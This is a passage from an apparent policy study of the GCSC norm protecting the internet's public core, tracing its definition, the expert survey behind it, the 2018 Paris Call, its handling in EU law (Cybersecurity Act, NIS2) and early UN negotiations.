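Much of the public core is intangible. Kolkman had already written on the Internet Society's blog that it includes "the state of the global routing table", the constantly changing record of which network can reach which addresses. Someone can damage that record without touching a machine.

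The definition also has two small exclusions. It covers only "non-military" generic top-level domains (endings such as .com and .org), which leaves out .mil, the domain of the US armed forces. It also leaves out cable systems that serve "the customers of individual companies", which may exclude some of the private cables that large technology firms lay for their own traffic.

In 2019 the commission deleted the word "physical" from the fourth category and added wireless links, mobile phone networks and broadcasting to it. It also added the systems that keep computers' clocks accurate to the third category, and made software and data centres categories of their own. The software category includes programs that "large portions of the Internet-using public" rely on and the systems that deliver their updates. The data centre category includes physical access control and maintenance. None of these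 lists is complete, because every entry "includes but is not limited to" the items named. In 2018 the commission noted that "some experts" believed far more categories deserved protection, and in 2019 it dropped the word "some".

Even the commission does not seem to have treated the longer list as settled. Its 2021 statement refers to "four broad elements" and cites the Bratislava text without mentioning the additions. In 2024, Kolkman described the two definitions as the same.

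The commission's norm thus protects much more than Broeders proposed. He wanted a "lowest common denominator" core, close to the minimum the internet needs to function, because he expected a smaller core to win more support. But he also proposed that governments not interfere with it at all in pursuit of national interests, while the commission asks them only to avoid damage that is intentional, substantial and general. This narrower prohibition makes the longer list of protected infrastructure easier for governments to accept, because they may still break into a data centre, for example, as long as the general population does not suffer.

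### What the expert survey can show

The commission based its definition on a survey. Respondents rated each kind of infrastructure from zero ("unworthy of special protection") to ten ("essential to include in the protected class"). Every category scored between 6.02 and 9.01. The Bratislava document states that the commission "accordingly" defined the core as its four categories.

Woodcock's working group presented the survey results in New Delhi in its *Report of the GCSC Critical Infrastructure Assessment Working Group* (2017). The survey covered 17 kinds of traditional infrastructure, such as water, aviation and hospitals, and 11 kinds of internet infrastructure. An earlier version had several hundred detailed questions, which few people found time to answer, so the group shortened it to take a few minutes. Respondents also rated their own expertise in four fields: diplomatic, military,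 internet governance and internet technology.

The report gives no total number of respondents, but the axes of its charts run to 120 or 150 people, which suggests a sample of at least a hundred or so. Respondents chose themselves. In mid-November 2017 Woodcock posted a call with an open link to a North American operators' list, and sent the same call to African operators and a similar one to the Swiss list. In the North American version, Woodcock described the survey as part of an effort to restrain governments' cyber attacks, and called the idea reasonably popular everywhere "except the US, Russia, and China". People who disliked the project had little reason to take part, though a few did, including one who compared it to a sign asking burglars to stay away.

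The wording also pushed scores up. Respondents rated each category on a slider that ran from definitely not worthy of protection on the left, through "no opinion" in the middle, to definitely worthy of protection on the right. Hendrik Jaeger, a member of the Swiss list, asked whether a low score would mean that governments were free to attack that category. Woodcock confirmed that any score left of the middle implied this. Few network engineers will say that attacking data centres is acceptable, and Jaeger himself answered that governments should leave all civilian infrastructure alone.

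We can learn very little about where the core ends from the fact that no category was rated unworthy. If the middle of the slider is five, a score of 6.02 is only about one point above neutral. There was no clear gap between worthy and unworthy categories, so the commission had to draw the line itself. The report's summary chart appears to list the internet categories by score. It begins with routing, domain names, certificates and cables, which became the four categories of 2018. Financial transactions come next, followed by wireless, software and data centres. In 2019 the commission added the last three but left out financial transactions, although they seem to have scored higher. That may well have been sensible, since online banking runs on the internet and is hardly part of its core, but the scores cannot have been the reason.

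The survey is better evidence for an order of priority. People who run networks put routing and domain names first, and few engineers would disagree. The survey can't support the finer details of the list, because respondents scored groups of items together. The question on certificates also covered password managers, logging in through Facebook, and spam blacklists. The commission kept password managers and dropped the other two, although respondents couldn't score any of them separately.

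### Three invented cases

A made-up example shows how the clauses work together. Suppose that twelve equal undersea cables connect Ruritania to the rest of the world, each 60 per cent full, and a hostile navy cuts one. The cut is intentional and the cable is on the list, but the traffic moves to the other eleven, which are now about 65 per cent full, and hardly anyone notices. The commission's commentary would leave this cut outside the norm. If the navy cuts six, the traffic needs 7.2 cables and only six remain, so a sixth of it has nowhere to go. Most people would call that substantial. The threshold is somewhere between one cable and six, but the norm doesn't specify where. It is also unclear whether six cuts over six months count as one "activity" or six harmless ones.

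If an island of 100,000 people has a single cable, one cut disconnects everyone there and changes nothing for the rest of the world. Whether the norm applies depends on whether "general" availability means availability to the island's population or to the world's.

In the second case, an intelligence agency falsely announces that it can deliver traffic for the addresses of one company, which has 40,000 customers. For twenty minutes it receives the company's traffic, copies it and passes it on. The agency has deliberately corrupted the global routing table, and routing is the first item on the commission's list. But the norm almost certainly permits the operation, because it is limited in purpose and scope and the traffic still arrives. If other networks spread the false route and 30 million people lose service for two hours, the damage is general and substantial. The agency can then say that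 it never intended the damage, and whether it has violated the norm depends on which of the two readings of "intentionally" applies.

Tampering with the root zone, the master list at the top of the domain name system, is the clearest violation of the three. Suppose an attacker steals the key that signs the list and uses it to change the entry for a top-level domain with ten million names, so that other computers accept the change. Those computers keep copies of an entry for up to 48 hours and renew them at different times, so after a day about half of them, in every country, would be sending people to the wrong place.

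But suppose the operators correct the change within half an hour, after only about one computer in a hundred has fetched the false entry. A government could argue that such a small interruption was not substantial. Its critics would answer that the theft of the key had damaged trust in the whole system. Kolkman makes a similar point about intangible parts of the core, where lost trust can cause delayed and lasting harm.

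### Too broad and too vague

The first outside commenters were friendly but noticed the loose wording. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group with a board member on the commission, endorsed the principle in November 2017 but found the text "a little vague" about what the public core was. The Bratislava document added detail on that point the following May but left "substantially" and "intentionally" undefined. After the final report, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, which had helped run the commission, was still advertising a discussion of "the need to further define the concept" in *Protecting the public core of the internet*.

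The list also drew the opposite complaint, that it covered too much. One survey respondent saw no need to give password managers special protection, because the decent ones also work offline and an attack on their servers would be an inconvenience. The same respondent thought the volunteers who distribute encryption keys were more exposed and harder to replace, yet one survey question covered both. Another thought that putting non-critical services in the same class as water and sewage treatment would devalue the protection of things people need to stay alive. A third, according to Woodcock's report, pointed out that engineers build many of these systems with spare copies, so any one of them is dispensable even where the class as a whole is critical.

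This last comment suggests the best defence of the long list, which is that listing an item does not by itself protect it. The norm applies only when damage to the item has general effects, and an attack on one password manager would rarely have any. But if the effects decide every case, the list adds little, and a reader could fairly ask why it is so detailed.

The commission replies in its final report that a norm can be too precise or too vague. States may not agree to a norm that is too precise, and whatever the drafters forgot to mention remains unprotected. If the norm is too vague, nobody knows what to do or expect. The commission aimed for a balance, with new norms to follow where gaps appear, and supplied background text to help with interpretation.

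Woodcock had put the same problem in more practical terms on the Swiss list. If the norm succeeded, military officers would have to remove the protected systems' addresses from their target lists. They might ignore the norm as impossible to act on if its definition was vague, but an overly specific definition would invite them to look for loopholes.

By that test, the commission was precise about the wrong thing. An officer can learn from the definition that an exchange point is part of the core, but gets no guidance on whether a planned operation against it would have a "substantial impact on the general population". Clearer wording would have reduced support for the norm, because any threshold set in users or hours would have ruled out some operation that a government wanted to keep. Every other government would also have known how much damage it could do without breaching the norm.

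Broeders argued in 2017 that diplomatic terms do not need precise definitions. The UN experts had used "critical infrastructure" throughout their 2015 report without defining it, and he thought "public core" could work the same way, becoming more specific over the years in response to events. The comparison is imperfect because no state can designate the public core as its own, so governments would have to settle its limits by arguing over actual incidents.

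Looking back in 2024, Kolkman doubted that diplomats needed the technical list at all. He noted that lists of technologies go out of date, and that damage to the general availability or integrity of the internet "will be easy for anybody to see". He is surely right about a day-long attack on the root zone. A twenty-minute hijack or damage to a fourth or fifth cable is harder to judge, and intelligence agencies have far more reason to attempt operations of that size.

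## The Paris Call of 2018

On 12 November 2018, a year after the GCSC published its norm, President Emmanuel Macron of France presented the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting held that year in Paris. The Call is a short declaration of nine principles on subjects ranging from election interference to the theft of trade secrets. The second principle concerns the public core, and through it a large group of states endorsed the commission's wording for the first time.

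### How France came to include the norm

The French government wrote the text after consulting companies, nongovernmental organisations and other governments, mainly European ones. Its question-and-answer sheet, *The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (2018), describes the text as a "political declaration". Access Now, a digital rights group, helped draft it, according to Fortune (2018). *France seeks global talks on cyberspace security* (Inquirer, 2018) reported that one aim was to restart the code-of-conduct talks that had stalled in 2017.

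French officials could easily have known about the commission's norm. Their foreign ministry was a partner of the commission, and one commissioner, Frédérick Douzet, was a French academic. The Paris Call website names the commission as the most notable source of proposals to protect the internet's core functions.

It is less clear why France wanted the norm. The question-and-answer sheet covers international law, secure products and private hacking, but does not mention the public core. An official in Macron's office told Reuters, in remarks that Fortune repeated, that the internet was managed by a private technical community but was "not governed". Broeders had started from nearly the opposite worry, that governments would interfere with what that community had built. France probably included the norm because it was ready to use and came from a commission that France already supported.

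### From a prohibition to a shared aim

In the French Foreign Ministry's English text, the principle has the same eighteen consecutive words as the commission's version, from "activity" to "Internet", and differs only in the words around them.

| Element | GCSC, November 2017 | Paris Call, November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Actors "should not conduct or knowingly allow" the activity | Supporters affirm their "willingness to work together" to "prevent" it |
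| Damage covered | Intentional and substantial, to general availability or integrity | Same |
| Reservation | "Without prejudice to their rights and obligations" | None in the principle, but the preamble reaffirms international law |
| Link to stability | "and therefore the stability of cyberspace" | None |
| Meaning of "public core" | Examples in a note, then a separate definition | No definition |

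The first change matters most. The commission's norm prohibits an act, while the Call's supporters express a willingness to cooperate against that act. A government that signed the Call and then deliberately took a continent's routing offline would be hypocritical, but it would not have broken a promise to refrain, because the principle contains none. Given the Call's purpose, one could reasonably argue that nobody can sincerely work to prevent attacks while carrying them out, but an accused government would point to the wording.

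In another respect, "prevent" is broader than the original, because it covers attacks by criminals and other outsiders and calls for active measures, whereas the commission's norm is mainly about restraint. But the change presents governments more as protectors of the core than as the main threat to it. The commission objected in 2021 when others used its term to argue for more state control, and the Call's wording makes that argument a little easier.

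The missing reservation probably makes no practical difference, because supporters of the Call reaffirm that the whole UN Charter applies to states' use of digital technology, which preserves the right of self-defence. They also reaffirm that international humanitarian law applies, one of the points on which the UN experts had split in 2017. The commission had used its saving clause to avoid that dispute. France took the position that humanitarian law applies, and asked every government that wanted to endorse the public core principle to agree.

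The English and French versions also differ. The French Foreign Ministry's French text omits "general" before "availability", and the commission later based its exception for limited operations on that word. The French text still keeps a threshold, because it requires harm *dans une large mesure*, "to a large extent". The introductory commitment is also firmer in French, where supporters declare themselves *résolus à agir de concert*, "resolved to act together", rather than willing to. The Call has no body to interpret it, so no one has had to settle which version counts.

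### What a signature requires

A government joins the Paris Call by filling in an online form. It does not have to pass a law, change its military doctrine or report on anything. The French government wrote in 2018 that it did not want "a complex system or bureaucracy" to monitor what followed. The only follow-up in the Call's text was an agreement to meet again at two conferences in 2019.

For nearly all the states involved, signing therefore counts as endorsement, the second of the six levels of adoption. France reached the third level, restatement, because it put the norm into a text of its own.

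### Who signed, and who did not

Support for the Paris Call grew quickly for a year and then levelled off. France announced 51 state supporters at the launch, including every EU member, according to the Inquirer's *51 states pledge support for global cybersecurity rules* (2018). The French Foreign Ministry's *Liste des soutiens à l’Appel de Paris* (2019) listed 67 by August 2019, and GZERO Media reported 74 that November, together with more than 600 companies and other private bodies. Two years later, about 80 states and more than 700 companies supported the call.

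The number of states supporting the Call has hardly changed since February 2021, when the German Marshall Fund counted 79. In April 2025 the Call's home page, the Paris Call's *For trust and security in cyberspace* (2021), listed 81 states, 36 public authorities, 390 civil society organisations and 706 companies. In August 2026 *Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace*, a page by the Paris Peace Forum, the annual conference on international cooperation that hosts the initiative, still gave the number of states as 80. The net gain since February 2021 is therefore at most two states, one of which is the United States.

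The Trump administration had declined to sign, as GigaLaw's *U.S. Joins 80 Countries in International Agreement on Cybersecurity* (2021) noted when Vice President Kamala Harris announced American support in November 2021. Its reasons are uncertain. Tech Newsday's *International Cybersecurity Partnership Gets U.S. VP Support* (2021) attributed the refusal to the absence of China and Russia, but cited no official. A 2018 Tashkent Times report attributed all three countries' absence to resistance to standards for cyberweapons. That explanation does not fit the United States well, since it had promoted norm 13(f) at the UN. The Biden administration joined without any change to the text, which suggests that the Trump administration's politics mattered more than the wording.

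The European Union joined as an institution in the same week, according to EU Reporter's *President von der Leyen announces the EU will join the Paris Call* (2021), although all its members had signed three years earlier.

China and Russia have not joined the Paris Call, and neither seems to have published its reasons. Both would have found the preamble's passage on humanitarian law hard to accept. The preamble also calls the Budapest Convention on cybercrime "a key tool", and Russia has always refused to join that treaty.

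The absence of countries outside both camps does more damage to the norm's prospects. Broeders had hoped above all to win over undecided "swing states", but Brazil, India and South Africa were not on the Paris Call's official list, *The supporters*, in June 2025. Israel, Malaysia and Nigeria were also missing. Eight of the 16 countries that supplied the GCSC's commissioners had not signed the Paris Call, even though it contained the commission's best-known norm.

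Companies and local authorities sometimes signed where their national governments had not. They include the Chinese firm Huawei, the Russian firm Kaspersky, the Brazilian state of São Paulo and a cybersecurity centre in the Indian state of Karnataka.

### What the working groups produced

For its first two years, the Call depended on its supporters' own projects. Canada, Microsoft and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, for example, ran workshops on election interference and published a collection of good practices. France then set up six working groups, which reported in November 2021. One was meant to recruit more supporters but, judging by the figures, had little success. Another, whose results appear in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The Third Anniversary of the Paris Call*, sought a larger role for companies and civil society in the UN talks. Kaspersky and Cigref, an association of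 large French companies and public bodies, led a third, on practical security measures (Jacob, 2021, *Kaspersky unites with Cigref to co-chair Paris Call working group*).

The fourth group dealt with norms, under Microsoft, the security company F-Secure and the University of Florence. Its report, the Paris Call's *Advancing International Cyber Norms*, contains advice on how to win more support for the public core principle:

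- Supporters should keep the term "public core" and avoid "critical infrastructure", because countries disagree about what is critical and may nationalise infrastructure in a crisis.
- They should make clear that the principle does not prevent law enforcement or intelligence collection, as some governments mistakenly believed.
- They should also explain that it creates no new obligations of due diligence, meaning a state's duty to stop harmful activity from its territory. Developing countries in particular had worried about this.

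The last two points show what governments feared about accepting the norm, but they also narrow it. The commission had asked states not to "knowingly allow" damage, and the Call's supporters had said they would work to prevent it. Telling a hesitant government that the norm adds nothing to its existing duties may persuade it to sign, but it also makes signing less of a commitment.

In the report's advice on elections, the group recommended presenting any new norm as a version of an existing one, because many countries were hostile to new norms. Following that advice for the public core would mean tying the norm to critical infrastructure, which the group advised against. Doing so would make agreement easier but the norm less distinct.

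The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies had also planned a standing group on the public core to consider monitoring and develop a common understanding of what counts as a violation. The 2021 recommendations on the principle include no test for identifying violations.

### Activity in 2025 and 2026

The Call is now mainly a name for projects on AI and cybersecurity. In November 2024, the Paris Peace Forum set up a "Strategic and Foresight Hub" under it. The hub held five workshops and released a report at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. For *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) surveyed the Call's community over four weeks and received 50 responses from 20 countries, mostly in Europe and North America. The Call had about 1,200 supporters at the time, so at most about 4 per cent of them responded. The report covers lessons from cyber policy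 for governing the hostile use of AI and does not measure whether supporters had kept to the nine principles.

In July 2026 the Forum launched a network to collect evidence on the misuse of AI in cyberspace and described it as "building on the spirit of the Paris Call" (Paris Peace Forum, 2026). But in April 2025 the top announcement on the Call's own home page was still the one from November 2021 welcoming the United States and the EU.

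### Is endorsement too cheap to matter?

Signing the Paris Call demands nothing of a government, so critics can fairly object that a signature reveals little about what that government will do. The list of supporters partly supports this objection, since it includes a recording studio, a travel agency and more than a dozen American chambers of commerce in different countries, and has separate entries for Dell and Dell Technologies. Donald Trump's first administration refused to sign, but the United States was still listed in June 2025, five months after he returned to office. His administration may have deliberately chosen to stay, but the country would have remained listed without any action.

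Defenders reply that the Call was never meant to enforce anything, and that a long list of signatories can help in later negotiations. The German Marshall Fund argued that a larger and more diverse group of signatories would have more credibility in the UN talks. On this view, a diplomat defending the public core can cite the support of 80 governments, rather than only 28 commissioners.

The French Foreign Ministry's *Réponse de la France à la résolution 73/27* (2019), a reply to two UN resolutions, reported to the UN that 66 countries and nearly 500 other bodies supported the Call. But its summary of the Call's principles left out the public core. The Council of Europe also used the number of supporters to promote its own treaty, the Budapest Convention.

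The GCSC cited the Call most directly. When its co-chair, Latha Reddy, presented the final report in November 2019, she cited the Call's endorsement of the commission's principles as evidence of success, according to a session report on the commission. The commission had already pointed to the Call's special reference to the public core in a briefing for governments, ICANN's *Meeting with the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC)*. The commission was also an early signatory, as its *Global Commission Signs the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (2018) records, so it was partly citing a declaration it had helped to support.

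Every party that cited the Call had written it, contributed to it or gained from one of its clauses. Their citations help promote the Call, which is a real benefit when a proposal is competing for attention. But none of them provides the harder-to-find evidence that the defenders' argument needs, such as a government with no part in the project invoking the public core principle against a state it accuses of an attack.

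In November 2026, Macron hosted the signing of a second declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The text names five earlier efforts on which it builds but omits the 2018 Call. All five concern AI, so the omission may only reflect the choice of subject. Critics had said the 2018 Call lacked teeth, and the French safety group CeSIA made the same complaint about the new declaration within a day, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

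## EU law and EU statements

When France presented the Paris Call in November 2018, negotiators in Brussels were a few weeks from settling a law that also contained the phrase "public core". The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) made ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, permanent and set up a system for certifying the security of digital products. It also tasked ENISA with helping governments develop policies that keep the public core working. The EastWest Institute, one of the two organisations in the GCSC's secretariat, announced the result under the headline *European Union Embeds Protection of the Public Core of the Internet*. The Act includes the phrase but not the prohibition, which was already missing from the amendment that introduced the phrase.

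### How the phrase entered the bill

The European Commission drafts EU laws. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amend and approve them. The Commission proposed the Cybersecurity Act in September 2017, two months before the GCSC published its norm. Article 5 of the draft covered ENISA's work on EU policy. According to the German think tank cep, the Commission named two subjects for ENISA to support in the article's fourth paragraph, electronic identity and the security of electronic communications.

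On 30 April 2018 an amendment in the Parliament's industry committee proposed a third subject, under which ENISA would support policies to "sustain the general availability or integrity of the public core of the open internet". It gave examples of what the core contains: the domain name system, the routing protocol BGP, the newer addressing protocol IPv6, all top-level domains and the root zone. Parltrack, a database of parliamentary records, lists it as Amendment 286 in *Activities of Pavel TELIČKA related to 2017/0225(COD)*. Telička, a Czech MEP, followed the bill for the liberal group.

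Marietje Schaake, a Dutch MEP from the same group, was also one of the GCSC's 28 commissioners. Three weeks after the amendment, the GCSC's *Motion for resolution to support the GCSC and Public Core Norm* (2018) credited her with amendments to the ENISA bill that endorsed the norm. One described protection of the public core as "an emerging norm" and named the commission as a supporter. The announcement quoted a newspaper that had called her Europe's most wired politician, but did not mention that she was a commissioner.

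Parltrack's entry for Amendment 286 does not list any co-signatories, so Schaake's authorship of that exact text is likely but unproven. She was certainly part of the effort. Less than six months after the commission published its norm, Schaake, one of its members, was asking a legislature to write the idea into law. In this case the commission had a member in the legislature, although its defenders describe it as a body that had to persuade governments from outside.

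That spring, Schaake was also working on a parliamentary resolution on cyber defence. She proposed that the Parliament use it to endorse the norm in full, including the words "should not conduct or knowingly allow". The full prohibition therefore went into a non-binding text, since such resolutions only express an opinion. The bill that would have legal force only assigned a task to an agency.

She probably had little choice, because the ENISA bill rested on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The committee wrote in its own report that ENISA was to respect the member states' powers over defence, national security and criminal law (European Parliament, *EU Cybersecurity Agency (ENISA) and information and communication technology cybersecurity certification*, 2018). A clause forbidding intelligence agencies to damage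 foreign networks would almost certainly have been outside the EU's powers, and governments would have removed it.

### From the committee to the final vote

The remaining steps attracted little attention, at least regarding the public core. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), a working document for the negotiations, dates the governments' common position to 8 June and the committee's report to 10 July. The Parliament's official summary of that report covers certification, staffing and the disclosure of software flaws, but not the public core. Negotiations followed in the autumn, and member states' ambassadors met to discuss the final text on 19 December.

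The Parliament approved the Act in March 2019 by 586 votes to 44, with 36 abstentions. The vote does not show that a large majority supported the norm. Parltrack lists 1,053 amendments to the bill, most of the public argument was about certification, and MEPs could have voted for the Act without ever having heard of the public core.

By then the drafters had split the contents of Amendment 286, putting the task in its own paragraph of Article 5 and the description of the core in recital 23.

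### What Article 5(3) requires

Under Article 5(3), ENISA assists member states and EU bodies in developing and promoting cybersecurity policies related to "sustaining the general availability or integrity of the public core of the open internet". The article keeps the commission's phrase about availability and integrity almost unchanged but omits its rule about conduct. It is addressed to ENISA, which advises, trains and coordinates but does not attack networks, so it does not restrain anyone who might attack them. Article 5(3) would not apply if a member state's intelligence agency took a foreign country's routing offline. A government could also ignore all of ENISA's advice on the subject without breaching the article.

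The task is broader than the norm in one way, because a policy to sustain the core can also deal with accidents. If ENISA persuaded operators to check route announcements, that might help internet users more than another promise of restraint by governments. But this is ordinary security work, and the EU could have assigned it to the agency without any norm.

Recital 23 draws more on Broeders than on the commission. It defines the core as the internet's "main protocols and infrastructure" and calls them a "global public good". Broeders used both phrases in 2015. The recital's examples are close to those in Amendment 286. Its list is open-ended but omits certificates and cables, two of the four categories in the commission's 2018 definition. The recital also does not name the commission, although Schaake proposed citing it.

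The articles of an EU regulation are binding. The recitals, which precede them, give the legislators' reasons, and a court may use them to interpret an unclear article. But the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that recitals have no binding force and cannot justify departing from the articles. A court could therefore consult recital 23 in a dispute over whether ENISA's task extends to certificate authorities, but a citizen could not rely on it to sue a government for failing to treat the internet as a global public good.

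The EastWest Institute's announcement blurs this distinction. It says the Act contains "a clear commitment to protect the public core", citing the global public good passage, which is in the recital, and ENISA's task of assisting with policies, which is less than a commitment to protect.

### The British objection

Even this modest wording was too much for the United Kingdom, then still a member state. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on ENISA* (2019) includes a statement in which the British government supported the Act as a whole but did "not recognise the term 'public core'". It gave three reasons:

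- The internet is a network of networks and therefore has no core.
- Governments could use the term to promote the fragmentation of the internet.
- "Public" could be taken to mean that governments are responsible for the internet, contrary to the multistakeholder model.

The first reason is the weakest. No single cable or exchange point holds the internet together, but Broeders and the commission meant functions on which everyone depends, such as the root zone. In the same statement, Britain also asked for more discussion of "the core functions that underpin the normal operation of the internet", which is very close to what recital 23 describes.

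The other two reasons proved more accurate, as the commission's 2021 complaint about the misuse of its term showed. Governments seeking more control would probably have found another phrase, but the word "public" made their case easier.

Britain may have worried that accepting the term in a harmless law would make it harder to resist in a UN text that did restrict states. This is more plausible than a wish to protect its intelligence services, which the statement does not mention and Article 5(3) would not have restricted.

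Less than five months earlier, Britain had joined every other EU member in endorsing the Paris Call, which contains the same term. Britain apparently objected to its use only when the term was about to become law. This supports critics who say that endorsing a declaration commits a government to little. The objection had no effect on the Act. Croatia announced the same day that it would abstain because it disliked the Croatian translation of "cyber".

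### Root servers and the NIS2 Directive

In December 2020 the European Commission proposed NIS2, a directive that sets security and reporting duties for organisations in important sectors. A directive requires member states to achieve a result but lets them write their own laws to do so. NIS2 has affected the public core in two ways.

Article 7 of the final directive, which the European Union (2022) adopted two years later, requires each member state to have a national cybersecurity strategy that includes policies on sustaining the "general availability, integrity and confidentiality" of the public core of the open internet. Where relevant, these policies must also cover the security of undersea cables. This is stronger than Article 5(3) because it places a duty on governments and not only on an agency that helps them.

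Article 7 also adds confidentiality, which the commission's norm omits. The addition constrains member states little and does not make espionage unlawful, because the duty is to protect networks, not to refrain from spying on them. A government can satisfy the article with a policy for protecting its own networks from foreign eavesdroppers while its intelligence service taps cables elsewhere.

The other concerns the root name servers at the top of the domain name system. The recital wording in Parltrack's *Activities of Maria-Manuel LEITÃO-MARQUES related to 2020/0359(COD)* shows that the Commission's proposal would have covered their operators. There are 13 root servers, each a named service that runs on many machines around the world. RIPE NCC, the Amsterdam-based organisation that distributes internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia, runs one of the 13.

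Bart Groothuis, the Dutch MEP in charge of the bill, proposed to exclude root name servers. He argued in his draft report (European Parliament, 2021) that regulating them was contrary to the EU's vision of an open and unfragmented network, and that it could encourage states that favour "a top-down, state-controlled Internet governance approach". If the EU claimed authority over root servers because their operators were in Europe, other governments could make the same claim about operators or machines on their own territory, and the operators might receive conflicting orders. The final directive exempts root name servers but covers top-level domain registries and many other domain name services.

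Because of the exemption, regulators cannot use NIS2 to make a root operator report an incident or fix a weakness, even though the root zone is the clearest example of the public core. Europe relies instead on the operators to cooperate voluntarily, which they have a good record of doing.

The exemption is evidence that the EU takes self-restraint over internet governance seriously, but not that the norm caused the exemption. In one sense the decision is closer to Broeders's original idea than anything else in EU law, since a legislature had the power to intervene in the core and decided not to. However, the commission's norm forbids damage, and a duty to report incidents would not have damaged anything. Groothuis's stated reason was also the multistakeholder model, which Britain had wanted to protect from the term "public core".

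### Strategies and declarations

The EU's other texts follow the same pattern, with legal and policy documents that concentrate on resilience and leave restraint to political declarations.

The EU cybersecurity strategy, which the Commission published with the NIS2 proposal in December 2020, announced a contingency plan for extreme scenarios affecting the global root server system. In March 2021, the Council's conclusions on the strategy called for faster uptake of internet security standards. These measures would make the internet's core harder to damage, but they do not include a promise not to damage it.

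The terminology has also varied. A recital in the European Commission's proposed *Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), on the security of digital products, refers to infrastructure providers that support "core functions of the open Internet", which is nearly the expression Britain had preferred. But the EU had not abandoned the older term, "public core", which appeared in the final NIS2 text three months later.

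The EU has come closest to restating the prohibition in the Declaration for the Future of the Internet of April 2022, a political statement with no legal force. The EU and all its members joined it, as did the United States, Britain and others. The participants promised to "refrain from undermining" the technical infrastructure essential to the internet's general availability and integrity. Unlike the Paris Call's principle, this is a promise of restraint by governments. The declaration avoids the words "public core", so Britain could accept it.

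### Did the EU codify the norm?

The EU has reached codification, the fourth of the six levels of adoption, for some parts of the norm but not for others.

| Text | Who has a duty | What the duty is | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCSC norm, 2017 | States and non-state actors | Not to damage the core or knowingly allow others to | None |
| Cybersecurity Act, Article 5(3), 2019 | ENISA | To assist with policies that sustain the core | Binding |
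| Declaration for the Future of the Internet, 2022 | Participating governments | Not to undermine essential technical infrastructure | None |
| NIS2, Article 7, 2022 | EU member states | To adopt policies that sustain the core | Binding |

The EU has codified the concept of a public core and a duty to protect it, which every binding text in the table imposes. It has not codified the commission's rule of restraint, which it has only endorsed and restated (the second and third levels) in non-binding texts.

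The one good argument for the stronger claim is that, under the norm, states should also not "knowingly allow" attacks by others, and a government with a serious policy for protecting the core is better able to notice and stop them. NIS2 may help governments meet that part of the norm, but it does not specifically require them to stop attacks on the core in other countries.

Other EU laws do prohibit attacks on networks. A 2013 directive, which predates Broeders's report by two years, requires member states to criminalise serious interference with information systems, with heavier maximum penalties when the target is critical infrastructure. It covers only interference "without right", which leaves out much of what a government authorises its own agencies to do. In May 2019 the Council created sanctions against people and organisations behind major cyber attacks from outside the EU, and listed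 submarine cables among the critical infrastructure concerned. Neither law mentions the public core, and both are directed at criminals and foreign attackers rather than at member states' own operations.

Evidence of implementation, the fifth level, is also hard to interpret, because ENISA was already publishing guidance on securing the domain name system in 2010. Later reports on the subject therefore do not show that Article 5(3) changed its work. A change in the targeting rules of a member state's armed forces or intelligence service would be better evidence, but neither the Act nor NIS2 requires one.

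### The proposal to replace the Act

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), a regulation that would repeal the 2019 Act. The proposal covers ENISA, certification and the security of digital technology supply chains. The Commission published it with a directive to simplify parts of NIS2. Digital Watch's *EPRS reveals critical Cybersecurity Act impact assessment gaps* reports that both proposals went to the Parliament's industry committee, where Amendment 286 had begun eight years earlier. The Parliament's research service found the case for reform strong but the Commission's analysis incomplete in several places.

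Repeal would remove Article 5(3) and recital 23, so ENISA would keep its public core task only if the new regulation provides for it. The registries that run Europe's national domains, such as .nl and .fr, seem satisfied with the substance. Their association, CENTR (2026), welcomed the renewal of ENISA's mandate to support "essential infrastructure" in a June comment. That category is broader, and support for it would not necessarily preserve the term "public core".

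The registries were more worried about other parts of the bill. A new framework for trusted suppliers would apply to them, and CENTR feared disproportionate obligations. RIPE NCC asked for less paperwork for small domain name providers, a clearer reason for collecting the address ranges of regulated organisations, and a strong multistakeholder approach to the internet's core technical functions. These operators were mainly asking governments to regulate the core carefully, whereas the commission's worry in 2018 had been that governments would attack it.

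The member states' own duty is in Article 7 of NIS2, so it does not depend on the outcome for ENISA. Repealing the 2019 Act would leave Article 7 in place unless legislators also changed it through the accompanying directive.

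## How the norm fared at the United Nations

Britain's objection to the term "public core" had no effect on EU law, because the other governments did not need its agreement. At the United Nations a similar objection could keep the term out, because the two groups that discussed cyber norms there between 2019 and 2021 worked by consensus. Neither group used "public core" in its agreed text. One accepted a substitute phrase as an example of what norm 13(f), on critical infrastructure, may cover. The other settled for a looser reference to keeping the internet available and intact.

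### A proposal that needed a sponsor

The General Assembly created two groups in December 2018. The United States sponsored a new Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), with members from 25 states, and Russia sponsored the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which was open to any UN member.

The GCSC could not negotiate in either group. Nongovernmental organisations without UN accreditation could observe the OEWG only if no state objected, and some did, as the Netherlands complained in its comments on the group's first draft. Companies, academics and campaigners met informally with the diplomats for three days in December 2019. David Koh, the head of Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, a partner of the commission, chaired the meeting. But only a government could formally propose the commission's wording, and the Dutch government did.

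In the smaller group, six of the 25 experts came from countries whose governments had supported the commission: Estonia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and Switzerland. That may help explain why the subject came up, but the other 19, including the Chinese, Russian and American experts, still had to accept any wording on it.

### From "public core" to "technical infrastructure"

The OEWG's chair, the Swiss diplomat Jürg Lauber, circulated a first draft, known as the pre-draft, in 2020. It mentioned the public core, but the Dutch asked the group to go further and recommend the commission's 2019 norm as guidance for implementing norm 13(f). Their comments copied the norm word for word without crediting the commission. They argued that critical infrastructure no longer stops at national borders and that the internet is the best example. They also proposed the commission's norm on elections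 in the same way.

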